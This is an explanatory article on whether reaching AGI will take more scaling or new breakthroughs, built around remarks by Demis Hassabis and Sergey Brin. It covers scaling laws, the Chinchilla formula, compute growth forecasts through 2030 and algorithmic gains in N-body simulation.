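# Scaling or new breakthroughs: what Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin say it will take to reach AGI

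## What is the question, and how did Hassabis and Brin answer it in 2025?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, but people disagree about how capable it must be, and no agreed test for it exists. Several companies, including Google, intend to build such a system, and much of their effort goes into large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. These models have improved because developers used more computing power and data, and because researchers found better ways to build and train them. The dispute is whether larger versions of the existing models will reach AGI or whether someone must first discover a new method.

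In May 2025 the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked a version of this question to Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google. Both said that reaching AGI will take scaling and new breakthroughs. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Google's *Featured authors* page now lists him as chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

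### How developers make and run a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Nearly all large models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. In a transformer, the calculation for each token draws directly on the tokens before it. During training, chips can process many tokens at once, which made it practical to train on enormous amounts of text.

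The first and broadest stage of training is pretraining. Developers run trillions of tokens of text through the model, compare its prediction for each next token with the actual one, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Grammar and geography emerge without anyone writing them in by hand, because they help lower the error.

A pretrained model is good at continuing text but not reliably good at answering questions, so developers train it further, in a stage called post-training. In part of this stage, the model learns to imitate good answers. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The grader can be a person, a second model or, in mathematics and programming, a simple check that the answer is right or the code runs. The 2026 International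 AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, found that improvements were coming increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

Running the finished model is called inference. The model takes in the user's text and produces its reply one token at a time, normally with its parameters fixed. So-called reasoning models produce a long series of intermediate steps before answering.

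All of this takes compute, the amount of calculation, which researchers count in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs of 2025 were probably above 10²⁶, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*. Inference takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so the same model would use about 10¹⁴ FLOP on a reply of 500 tokens. If it produced 50,000 tokens of reasoning first, the reply would need about a hundred times as much. Hassabis counts both making a model with more compute and letting it work longer on each problem as scaling.

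### Scaling, algorithmic progress and breakthroughs

Scaling means improving a model by spending more compute, data or parameters on a known method. Algorithmic progress means improving the method, so that the same compute gives a better model or less compute gives an equally good one. The gains from the two multiply. If a laboratory gets ten times the compute and its researchers find techniques that need only a tenth as much compute for a given result, its next model should perform about as well as one built by the old techniques with a hundred times the original compute.

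A breakthrough here means a new idea on the scale of the transformer, though the line between that and ordinary algorithmic progress is a matter of judgement. In *Google DeepMind C.E.O. Demis Hassabis on Living in an A.I. Future* (2025), an episode of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork recorded the day after the conversation with Kantrowitz, Hassabis gave examples of past breakthroughs: transformers, DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Distillation is a much smaller advance than the transformer, and anyone who counts it as a breakthrough will count more breakthroughs in the past and expect more in the future. Hassabis also objected mildly to calling the scaling work "incremental", since keeping it going also takes a good deal of invention.

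Distillation also shows how hard it is to separate scale from method in the accounts. Hassabis told the Hard Fork hosts that Google could not build its Flash models, which are small and cheap to run, without larger "teacher" models to distil from. Their efficiency, which looks like a purely algorithmic gain, therefore also depends on earlier scaling.

### The conversation of 20 May 2025

Hassabis and Brin spoke on the Dialogues stage at I/O, Google's annual developer conference in Mountain View, California (Manyika, 2025, *Highlights from the Dialogues stage at I/O 2025*). Google's programme entry for the session names only Hassabis and Kantrowitz. Brin walked in as a surprise guest just after Kantrowitz had put on his microphone, which is some reason to think Brin's remarks were off-the-cuff. The Singju Post published a full transcript, which is generally a safer guide to the wording than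 Kantrowitz's edited version, *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics* (2025). The two differ in several places.

Kantrowitz began by asking how much more the leading models could improve, and why so many people expected the gains to level off. Hassabis answered that Google was seeing "incredible gains with the existing techniques" while also inventing new ones. He said that getting all the way to something like AGI "may require one or two more new breakthroughs", and that his teams had promising ideas they hoped to bring into Gemini.

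The next question was whether scale is "still the star" or "a supporting actor" in work on today's models. The full transcript cuts the question short, but Kantrowitz gives it in full. Hassabis said he had always thought you need both scale and innovation. In his view, a lab should push the techniques it knows to their limit, in data and in compute, while spending heavily on what might arrive six months or a year later. Then the next innovation, perhaps worth "a 10x leap in some way", can be combined with the growth in scale.

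He did not say what would improve tenfold. If he meant efficiency, the gain multiplies with added compute, as in the hundredfold example, and a laboratory could in principle get the same gain by using ten times the hardware. But some new ideas may bring an ability that the old method would not give at any size, and a multiplier can't describe that kind of gain. His case for AGI breakthroughs seems to depend on ideas of this second kind, since scaling could close a gap that requires only ten times the compute.

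Brin agreed that it takes both. On the compute side, he listed better chips, more chips, more power and bigger data centres. He said that algorithmic advances had outpaced computational ones in the N-body problem, which involves calculating how a group of objects, such as stars, move under one another's gravity. This was true "even with Moore's law", the long regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip. He said his guess was that algorithmic advances in AI would probably be even more significant than computational ones. He added that both were arriving together, so Google was benefiting from both.

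Kantrowitz asked Hassabis whether most of the improvement was coming from bigger data centres and more chips, and whether he foresaw a world "wallpapered" with them. The Singju Post quotes him as beginning his answer with "Well, no". The edited article omits those words, and it is unclear which half of the question they answered. Hassabis then said that Google would still need many more data centres, to serve the people using its models and to let the models think for longer on difficult and valuable tasks. Neither Hassabis nor Brin put a figure on how much of the progress came from scale.

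Hassabis and Brin also largely agreed about reasoning models. Both thought that giving AI systems time to think made them much stronger, and both cited AlphaGo as evidence. Brin added that a model can use tools or other AIs while it thinks, though the edited article attributes that remark to Hassabis. Kantrowitz then asked whether one of the missing advances was Deep Think, a Gemini mode announced that day that runs several lines of reasoning in parallel and checks them against one another. "Maybe part of one," Hassabis said. He named two other gaps. One was true invention, such as proposing a mathematical conjecture, whereas today's systems can at best solve one. The other was more accurate world models, meaning internal models of how an environment behaves.

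Hassabis and Brin agreed on how to reach AGI, though they differed in tone. Brin announced that Google fully intended Gemini to be the first AGI, while Hassabis thought the hype about AGI was overblown. Some coverage set the two men against each other. VentureBeat described a "philosophical tension" between them, "one chasing scale and first-mover advantage, the other warning of overreach", with Brin as the one chasing scale. In the same article's quotations, however, Brin ranked algorithms above compute, and Hassabis wanted known techniques scaled to the maximum.

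Their two best-known remarks are also about different things. The algorithmic advances Brin mentioned could all be small refinements that add up over years. The one or two breakthroughs Hassabis mentioned could be decisive even if most of the measured gains before and after them came from compute.

Others have tended to restate Hassabis's view more strongly than he put it. A few minutes after Hassabis said "may require", Kantrowitz reminded him that he had said the industry "needs" a couple more advances, and Hassabis did not correct him. Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* reported that he thought the industry would "probably" need them. Hassabis's own estimate two months later, in July 2025, was weaker than either. He called it "kind of 50/50" whether AGI needs new things or whether scaling the existing ones will be enough, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript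 for Demis Hassabis*.

### Two bars for AGI

Asked why he still found the term AGI useful, Hassabis said that people were confusing two ideas. One is what a typical person can do, which he suggested calling typical human intelligence. In the full transcript, he describes this as what "90% of humans can do". In the edited article, this became what 90% of humans can't do, which makes no sense as a description of a typical person. He granted that a system at this level would matter a great deal economically, but he would not call it AGI.

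His own standard for AGI is what the human brain can do as an architecture. He uses the brain because it is the only evidence we have that general intelligence is possible. A system would have to cover the range of things that the best humans in history did with that architecture, and his examples were Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie. No individual has ever met this standard, because it combines the achievements of many people.

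Hassabis requires consistency as well as range. He said in May 2025 that anyone could find an obvious flaw in a chatbot within minutes, perhaps a school mathematics problem it got wrong or a basic game it could not play. A team of experts should need a couple of months to find one in a system that deserved the name AGI. He described the test in more detail in his July interview with Lex Fridman. Testers would try the system on tens of thousands of cognitive tasks that humans can do, and a few hundred of the world's leading experts would get a month or two to look for an obvious flaw, each in their own subject.

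Fridman objected that humans have obvious limits too, and that experts would soon take the system's strengths for granted and focus on its remaining weaknesses. He wondered whether one astonishing feat would be a better sign of AGI than passing a long list of tests. Hassabis wanted both. He would look for feats such as arriving at special and general relativity when given everything written up to 1900, or inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go. A system should manage several such feats, in more than one field, and still have no gaps in its other abilities.

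Whether AGI needs a breakthrough depends largely on where one sets the bar. Hassabis told Hard Fork that gaps in capability and consistency separated the systems of the time from AGI. If the bar is a typical person, most of the capability gap disappears, because most people never propose a conjecture that mathematicians care about. Unreliability remains, but it is at least plausible that more training, more checking and longer reasoning will reduce it without any new idea. The capability gap returns if the bar is Einstein. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of text that people have already written. Reinforcement learning needs something to grade against, and no such reference exists for a theory nobody has thought of. This explains why someone with Hassabis's bar would expect to need something more, though it doesn't prove that present methods cannot get there.

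People who disagree about whether scaling will be enough may agree on every fact about the models and differ only in how they define AGI. Axios, for instance, defined it as AI that matches or surpasses most human capabilities, which is close to the standard that Hassabis had just declined to use.

### Before or after 2030

Near the end, Kantrowitz asked for a quick answer on whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030. Brin called 2030 a fine line and said before. Hassabis said "just after". VentureBeat and the Hard Fork hosts both report that Brin then told Hassabis to stop sandbagging, that is, to stop understating his prospects so as to beat them later. The Singju Post prints the line under Hassabis's name, evidently by mistake.

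The Hard Fork hosts asked Hassabis the next day how two people with the same information and plans could disagree. He said they hardly disagreed if one meant just before 2030 and the other just after. He thought AGI would most likely arrive in five to ten years, which from May 2025 means 2030 to 2035. DeepMind's founders had thought of AGI as roughly a 20-year mission when they started in 2010, and he considered it on track. He said his uncertainty came partly from the difficulty of forecasting that far ahead, partly from not knowing how many more breakthroughs AGI would take, and partly from its definition, for which he had always kept "quite a high bar". By May 2026 he was speaking of four years or even less, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

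Brin did not define AGI on stage, calling it "a spectrum" and not a completely precise thing. His "before" and Hassabis's "just after" may therefore be forecasts of different events. If Brin had in mind something closer to a typical person's abilities, his slightly earlier date would not show that he was more optimistic than Hassabis about the technology.

### Three questions in one

The exchange mixed three separate questions. Axios reported that Hassabis and Brin were asked whether scaling up today's models would be enough to reach AGI, or whether it would take new techniques. Kantrowitz had actually asked what part scale plays in work on today's models. Hassabis replied with advice on where a laboratory should put its effort, saying it should push known techniques to the limit while it works on the next ones.

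Researchers can try to measure how much of AI's past progress came from extra compute and how much from better methods. Brin's N-body example makes this comparison in another field, gravitational simulation. His guess about AI extends the example by assuming that language models resemble gravitational simulation in the relevant way and that the future will resemble the past.

We can't determine what would be enough for AGI from how much compute and algorithms each contributed to past progress. Even if compute produced nine-tenths of the improvement so far, the remaining gap could be one that no amount of compute will close. Or most of the improvement might have come from small, steady refinements to algorithms, in which case more of them might be enough without a breakthrough. Hassabis's "one or two" breakthroughs is a claim about what would be enough, and it depends on his bar for AGI.

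A separate question is which route would reach AGI soonest, and the head of a laboratory has to act on that one. A new idea might be faster or cheaper even if scaling would eventually be enough. Scale may also help researchers find a breakthrough if one is needed, because, as Hassabis told Hard Fork, better base models let you try more things on top of them. Someone who puts the odds at 50/50 has good reason to fund both routes, and Hassabis told Lex Fridman that about half of his laboratory's resources went into new ideas.

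This makes "both" a sensible policy for Google under almost any answer to the other two questions, so the agreement between Hassabis and Brin on stage is little evidence about whether scaling alone would reach AGI. Hassabis's leaning towards breakthroughs is some evidence, though he has a stake in the answer. In the same July interview he said that he quite likes it when the terrain gets harder, because progress then depends more on research and less on engineering, and research is where he thinks his laboratory is strongest.

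## What does more training compute buy, and how much more is coming?

Hassabis's advice to push known techniques to the limit makes sense only if more compute keeps producing better models. For pretraining, researchers can predict the improvement with formulas called scaling laws, which estimate a model's error from its size, the amount of training data or the compute used to train it.

The error they predict, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. Lower is better, and a model that was always certain and right would score zero. A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

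### How loss falls as models grow

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When nothing else limited the model, doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. More data and more compute also lowered the loss at similarly regular rates, with ten times the compute lowering it by about 11%. These relationships are power laws, meaning that multiplying the input by a given number always multiplies the loss by the same fraction.

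The network's proportions mattered very little. A transformer with a few wide layers had almost the same loss as one with many narrow layers and about the same number of parameters. This encouraged the view that scale matters more than design, though comparing transformers with one another can't show how a different kind of network would perform.

Since parameters and tokens both use compute, a developer with a fixed amount of it has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. With ten times the compute, they advised making the model about 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers broadly followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

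Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that these models were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on. They trained over 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which sets how large an adjustment training makes at each step and which developers lower gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule for every model and had taken some losses from partway through. A run that is still making large adjustments has a higher loss at that point than one planned to end there, so their method made shorter training look less effective than it was.

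DeepMind then tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher and was a quarter of the size, yet it did better on a large range of tests. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, it scored 67.5%, over seven points more than Gopher. This was algorithmic progress, since the compute was the same, although the researchers had improved the method for scaling models.

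The 20-to-1 rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers often train a small model on far more text than the rule recommends because small models are cheaper to run.

### The formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text. The remaining constants are determined by experiment. A and B set how large the extra losses are, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α =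 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). The size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.937. If the developer had ten times the compute and split it evenly, parameters and tokens would each grow by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The model would have 221 billion parameters and train on 4.4 trillion tokens. The size term would fall to 0.056 and the data term to 0.118, for a predicted loss of about 1.865.

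Two years later, *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) checked the constants. The team, from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 results from the positions and colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's charts. The published constants fitted these results badly. DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the data term by about 13% at a typical dataset size, and its software had stopped searching for the best constants too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. The team's own fit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. It supports the recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the original constants imply about 70, which contradicts how DeepMind trained Chinchilla.

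| Compute | Loss, published constants | Loss, re-fitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 10 times as much | 1.865 | 1.921 |
| 100 times as much | 1.814 | 1.886 |
| Unlimited | 1.690 | 1.817 |

Returns diminish with either set of constants. With the published ones, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.072 and the next lowers it by 0.051. The choice of constants has a larger effect on the estimate of how much improvement is left. Chinchilla's loss is 0.247 above the floor with the published constants and 0.157 with the re-fit. Nobody has observed the floor, and both estimates of it are extrapolated from models with at most about 16 billion parameters.

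### Why a small fall in loss can matter

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the pessimistic reading of these laws in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). Using the exponent Kaplan and colleagues found for compute, he calculated that halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. He also pointed out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of its predecessor. In most fields, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources.

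Ord's factor of a million is a pessimistic measure because it counts loss from zero, while the Chinchilla formula has a floor well above zero. Halving only the part of Chinchilla's loss above that floor takes about 100 times the compute with the published constants, or about 50 times with the re-fitted ones. That is still expensive, but companies have already increased compute by that much.

Returns to compute can diminish on one measure while growing on another. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 3% of the steps in a task, any mistake ruins the task, and each tenfold increase in compute removes a third of the mistakes. After two such increases, the error rate has fallen by shrinking amounts, from 3% to 2% to 1.3%, but the longest task the model can complete half the time has grown by increasing amounts, from about 23 steps to 34 to 52.

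Some evidence suggests that real models behave like this. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared the time horizons of models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Each tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the time horizon by roughly the same factor. Two families are a small sample, though, and neither includes the strongest models of 2026. Ord accepts the general point, and thinks the economic value of AI may grow much faster than the standard measures of quality, perhaps fast enough to justify the cost.

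We also can't use a scaling law to predict which abilities a model will have, because the loss is an average over every token. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a multiplication problem, and a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of one in a thousand to multiplying perfectly. Its average loss falls by about 0.0007, a hundredth of the drop from the first tenfold increase in the table. Researchers could not see this on the loss curve and would find it only by testing multiplication, just as DeepMind had to run exam questions to learn what Chinchilla could do.

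This is why people who disagree about AGI can accept the same scaling law. The law gives good reason to think that a larger model will predict text better, but it doesn't cover whether better prediction brings the ability to propose a new theory of physics, which is one of Hassabis's tests.

In January 2026, Hassabis said he saw "plenty of headroom" in techniques that researchers already know (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). In April, he told the 20VC podcast that scaling still delivered results, "although they're a bit less than they were at the start" (The Decoder, *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*). Both remarks fit a curve like Chinchilla's, which keeps falling, but more and more slowly. However, he gave no measurements either time, and in January he was talking about post-training and reasoning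 as well as pretraining.

### How fast compute is growing

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Training costs have grown more slowly, at about 3.5 times a year, partly because chips have improved. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 850 times as much as Chinchilla's. Laboratories publish little about their newest models, so outsiders cannot be sure that the fivefold growth has continued through 2026.

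The sites where developers could train larger models are easier to observe. Epoch AI measures their computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that was standard in 2023 and 2024. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Running the whole site at 40% of its maximum speed for 100 days could supply about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train one model, ten times what Grok 4 took, but in practice several companies share the site.

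Among the sites Epoch AI tracks, the record computing capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Growth looks slower over the next few years. The largest site Epoch AI lists for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s, about two and a half times Colossus 2's capacity in November 2026. At the old rate, capacity would have quadrupled over those fourteen months. Companies may have plans that Epoch AI doesn't know about.

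The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The leading laboratories have grown faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power has roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the chips in operation. But if the two largest users have a fifth of the world's compute, and theirs quadruples each year while the total triples, they would be using about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow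 hardly any faster than the world's total.

The industry would then have to grow faster, which would take an enormous amount of money. Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI calculates that for compute to grow fourfold each year from that level, spending would have to more than double annually, even with better chips. It thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. The companies would then have to borrow, raise money or draw on savings to keep expanding.

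Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

### What is feasible by 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from August 2024, is the most detailed study of the physical limits on scaling. It estimated the largest training run that each limit would allow by the end of the decade.

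| Limit | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Supply of chips, including their memory | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Text and other training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the calculation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The study concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, would probably be possible. Epoch AI expected power to become the tightest limit. A run of this size would need about 6 gigawatts, even with more efficient chips and a longer training period, and the largest data centres today are approaching one gigawatt. Building a gigawatt site takes about two years. A developer could spread the run over several sites if the connections between them were fast enough.

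The chip estimate assumes that one developer could devote the equivalent of 100 million H100s to training. Manufacturers had sold only about 20 million by the end of 2025, for all purposes. When Epoch AI wrote, advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, were limiting production. Memory seems to have kept up since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in March 2026 that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. Compute is still scarce, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in 2026.

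It is harder to judge whether there will be enough data. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would train a model of about 40 trillion parameters on about 800 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text. Counting images, video, audio and repeated use of the same material, it estimated that developers would have between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030. The run would need about twice the low estimate, or about 4% of the high one.

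The Chinchilla formula shows how a shortage of text would limit the gains from larger models. If Chinchilla's developers had found only 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term would have stayed at 0.163 however large they made the model. Even a model of unlimited size would then have had a loss of 1.853, hardly better than the 1.865 that ten times the compute achieves with enough text. Hoffmann and colleagues also warned that their results may not hold when a model is trained on the same text more than once, so we can't use the formula to estimate how useful repetition would be. Hassabis conceded in January that there was "some truth" in the worry about data running out, but he said developers could get more from the data they had and raised the possibility of training on text that models produce.

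More recent work has not lowered the 2030 estimate much. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, argued that growth in compute, investment, data, chips and energy could all continue until then. It named investor sentiment, tight regulation and supply bottlenecks among the most likely causes of a slowdown. Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, training compute would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2029 if it grew fivefold a year, at the end of 2030 if it grew threefold, and in early 2032 if it grew 2.5 times, the current rate for new chips.

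### The case for a slowdown from 2027

Toby Ord said in February 2026 that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that every kind of scaling needs exponentially growing inputs to deliver steady gains. He said much recent progress had come from reinforcement learning, which began with little compute and so could grow very quickly. He thought the compute used for it could grow about tenfold before matching that used for pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He suggested that scaling might then matter about half as much as it had, though he accepted that somebody could find a new way to scale.

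Ord's forecast is still hard to test, because he expected only a little slowing in 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows no slowing so far. Its highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Growth in training compute may also slow for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year and could last a full year by around 2029. Developers are unlikely to train for much longer than that, since better methods would appear while they waited. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, fivefold annual growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that larger projects take longer to build, and that investors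 spending hundreds of billions of dollars will want to see results before they fund the next increase.

A more pessimistic forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029 and that natural text will run out at about the same time. Another round of scaling as large as the one since ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years.

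In reply to Ord, a participant in the thread cited OpenAI's argument that the value of its models is also growing exponentially, so revenue from each generation can pay for the next. This could sustain growth for some time, and revenues in 2026 support the argument. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. But spending can't outgrow the world economy indefinitely, so rising revenue is more likely to delay the slowdown than prevent it.

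*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that progress would continue even if investment stopped growing as a share of the economy. If each year better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three and chips improve by a factor of 1.4, developers still get the equivalent of ten times more compute every 1.6 years. Epoch AI also sees no reason to expect progress to hit a "wall" in 2029, because companies spending at a constant rate would keep adding chips and could do research with the ones they already had.

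This reply's weak point is its assumption that methods would keep improving at the same pace. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also take compute. In the model behind *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, which can happen only if progress in methods slows too. If that model is right, a compute slowdown would be considerably more serious than the reply suggests.

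### What a slowdown would mean for new ideas

Suppose today's methods could reach AGI with a thousand times the compute of the largest current training run. If compute grew fivefold a year, developers would have that much in a little over four years. At 2.5-fold growth, it would take seven and a half years. If training budgets stopped growing and only chips improved, at the 49% a year that Epoch AI measures for performance per dollar, it would take about 17 years. Scaling could still be enough then, but laboratories would have a much stronger reason to look for another route.

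Ordinary efficiency gains would shorten the wait without changing how steeply the returns diminish. Ord points out that a method that needs a third of the compute for the same result shifts the curve without changing its shape. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to pursue a more ambitious improvement by finding approaches with larger exponents. With the published constants, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of Chinchilla's loss above the floor. If both exponents were 50% larger, it would remove about 40%, and the advantage would grow with each further tenfold increase.

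Ord thinks such an improvement may be possible, because people acquire general intelligence without reading an internet's worth of text. A method that learned as efficiently as people do could run in the data centres that companies have built for current methods, so the money spent on scaling would make the breakthrough more powerful. Hassabis described something similar in May 2025, when he spoke of combining the next innovation with the growth in scale.

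A slowdown would not by itself show that AGI needs a breakthrough, and it would make one harder to search for, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Epoch AI has estimated that experiments use about a third of the power that AI uses, and that training and inference each use about another third. If compute became scarce, laboratories would have to decide how much to divert from their customers and their largest models to experiments.

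## Does the history of computing support Brin's comparison?

If compute becomes scarce, progress will depend more on better methods, which Brin believes have mattered more than compute. As evidence, he cited the N-body problem in May 2025, saying algorithms for it had improved faster than hardware. He gave no figures, but astronomers and computer scientists have published enough to check whether his example is correct and typical.

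### Brin's view from 2024 to 2025

Brin had made a similar argument in September 2024, in All-In Summit's *In conversation with Sergey Brin*. He said he had read articles that extrapolated AI's power needs from 100 megawatts to one gigawatt, then ten, then a hundred. He wasn't sure he was "quite a believer", partly because recent algorithmic improvements were "maybe" outpacing the growth in compute.

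He doubted only that anyone should "blindly" extend the trend in training by a factor of a thousand. He didn't conclude that companies were building too much. Google was adding compute as quickly as it could and still turning cloud customers away.

By December 2025 Brin was more confident than he had been fifteen months earlier, when he said "maybe". A Stanford student asked him what would come next once developers ran out of data and compute, perhaps a new architecture or a better way of learning. Brin replied that such things had already been bigger factors than scaling, and he called compute the "dessert" after the main course of algorithmic work (Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025)). He thought scaling got more attention because data centres are conspicuous and because OpenAI and Anthropic had published scaling laws. He said the N-body example came from a chart he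 thought he had seen as a graduate student in the 1990s, covering the decades since the 1950s. He cited no measurement of AI on any of these occasions.

### Three ways to calculate gravity

An N-body program calculates the total gravitational pull on each of N bodies, moves each body a short distance, and repeats. Calculating the pulls takes nearly all the computation.

The obvious method, direct summation, adds up the pull of every body on every other. The number of steps grows as N², where N is the number of bodies, so doubling the number of bodies quadruples the work.

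In 1986 Josh Barnes and Piet Hut published a method that treats distant bodies as a group. It divides space into eight cells, divides each of those into eight, and continues until the smallest cells hold very few bodies. To find the pull on a star, the program starts with the largest cells. If a cell's width is small compared with its distance from the star, the program treats everything inside as a single mass. Otherwise it repeats the test on the smaller cells inside. If the threshold for the ratio of width to distance is two-thirds, for example, a cell one light year wide counts as one mass for any star more than one and a half light years away. The number of calculations per star grows with the logarithm of N, so the total grows as N log N.

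Leslie Greengard and Vladimir Rokhlin's 1987 fast multipole method also groups the bodies being pulled. The program calculates once how a distant group's pull varies across a whole cell, then applies the result to every body in that cell. Yokota and Barba (2010) explain in *Treecode and fast multipole method for N-body simulation with CUDA* that this makes the work grow in proportion to N, the number of bodies.

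For a million bodies, direct summation takes about 10¹² steps. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so the tree method takes about 2 × 10⁷ steps, a 50,000-fold reduction. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, an equal speedup takes between 15 and 16 doublings, or about 31 years.

| Bodies | Direct summation (steps) | Tree method (steps) | Gain | Years of hardware progress to match it |
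|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁶ | 10⁴ | 100 | 13 |
| 1 million | 10¹² | 2 × 10⁷ | 50,000 | 31 |
| 1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 33 million | 50 |

The gain from better algorithms grows with the size of the problem, so no single figure describes it. The comparison with hardware also depends on the dates chosen. At this rate, hardware would have become about a million times faster over the roughly 40 years that Brin's chart covered. That is 20 times the tree method's gain for a million bodies, and about equal to the fast multipole method's. The gain from algorithms is far larger than the gain from hardware only for larger simulations or over a shorter period.

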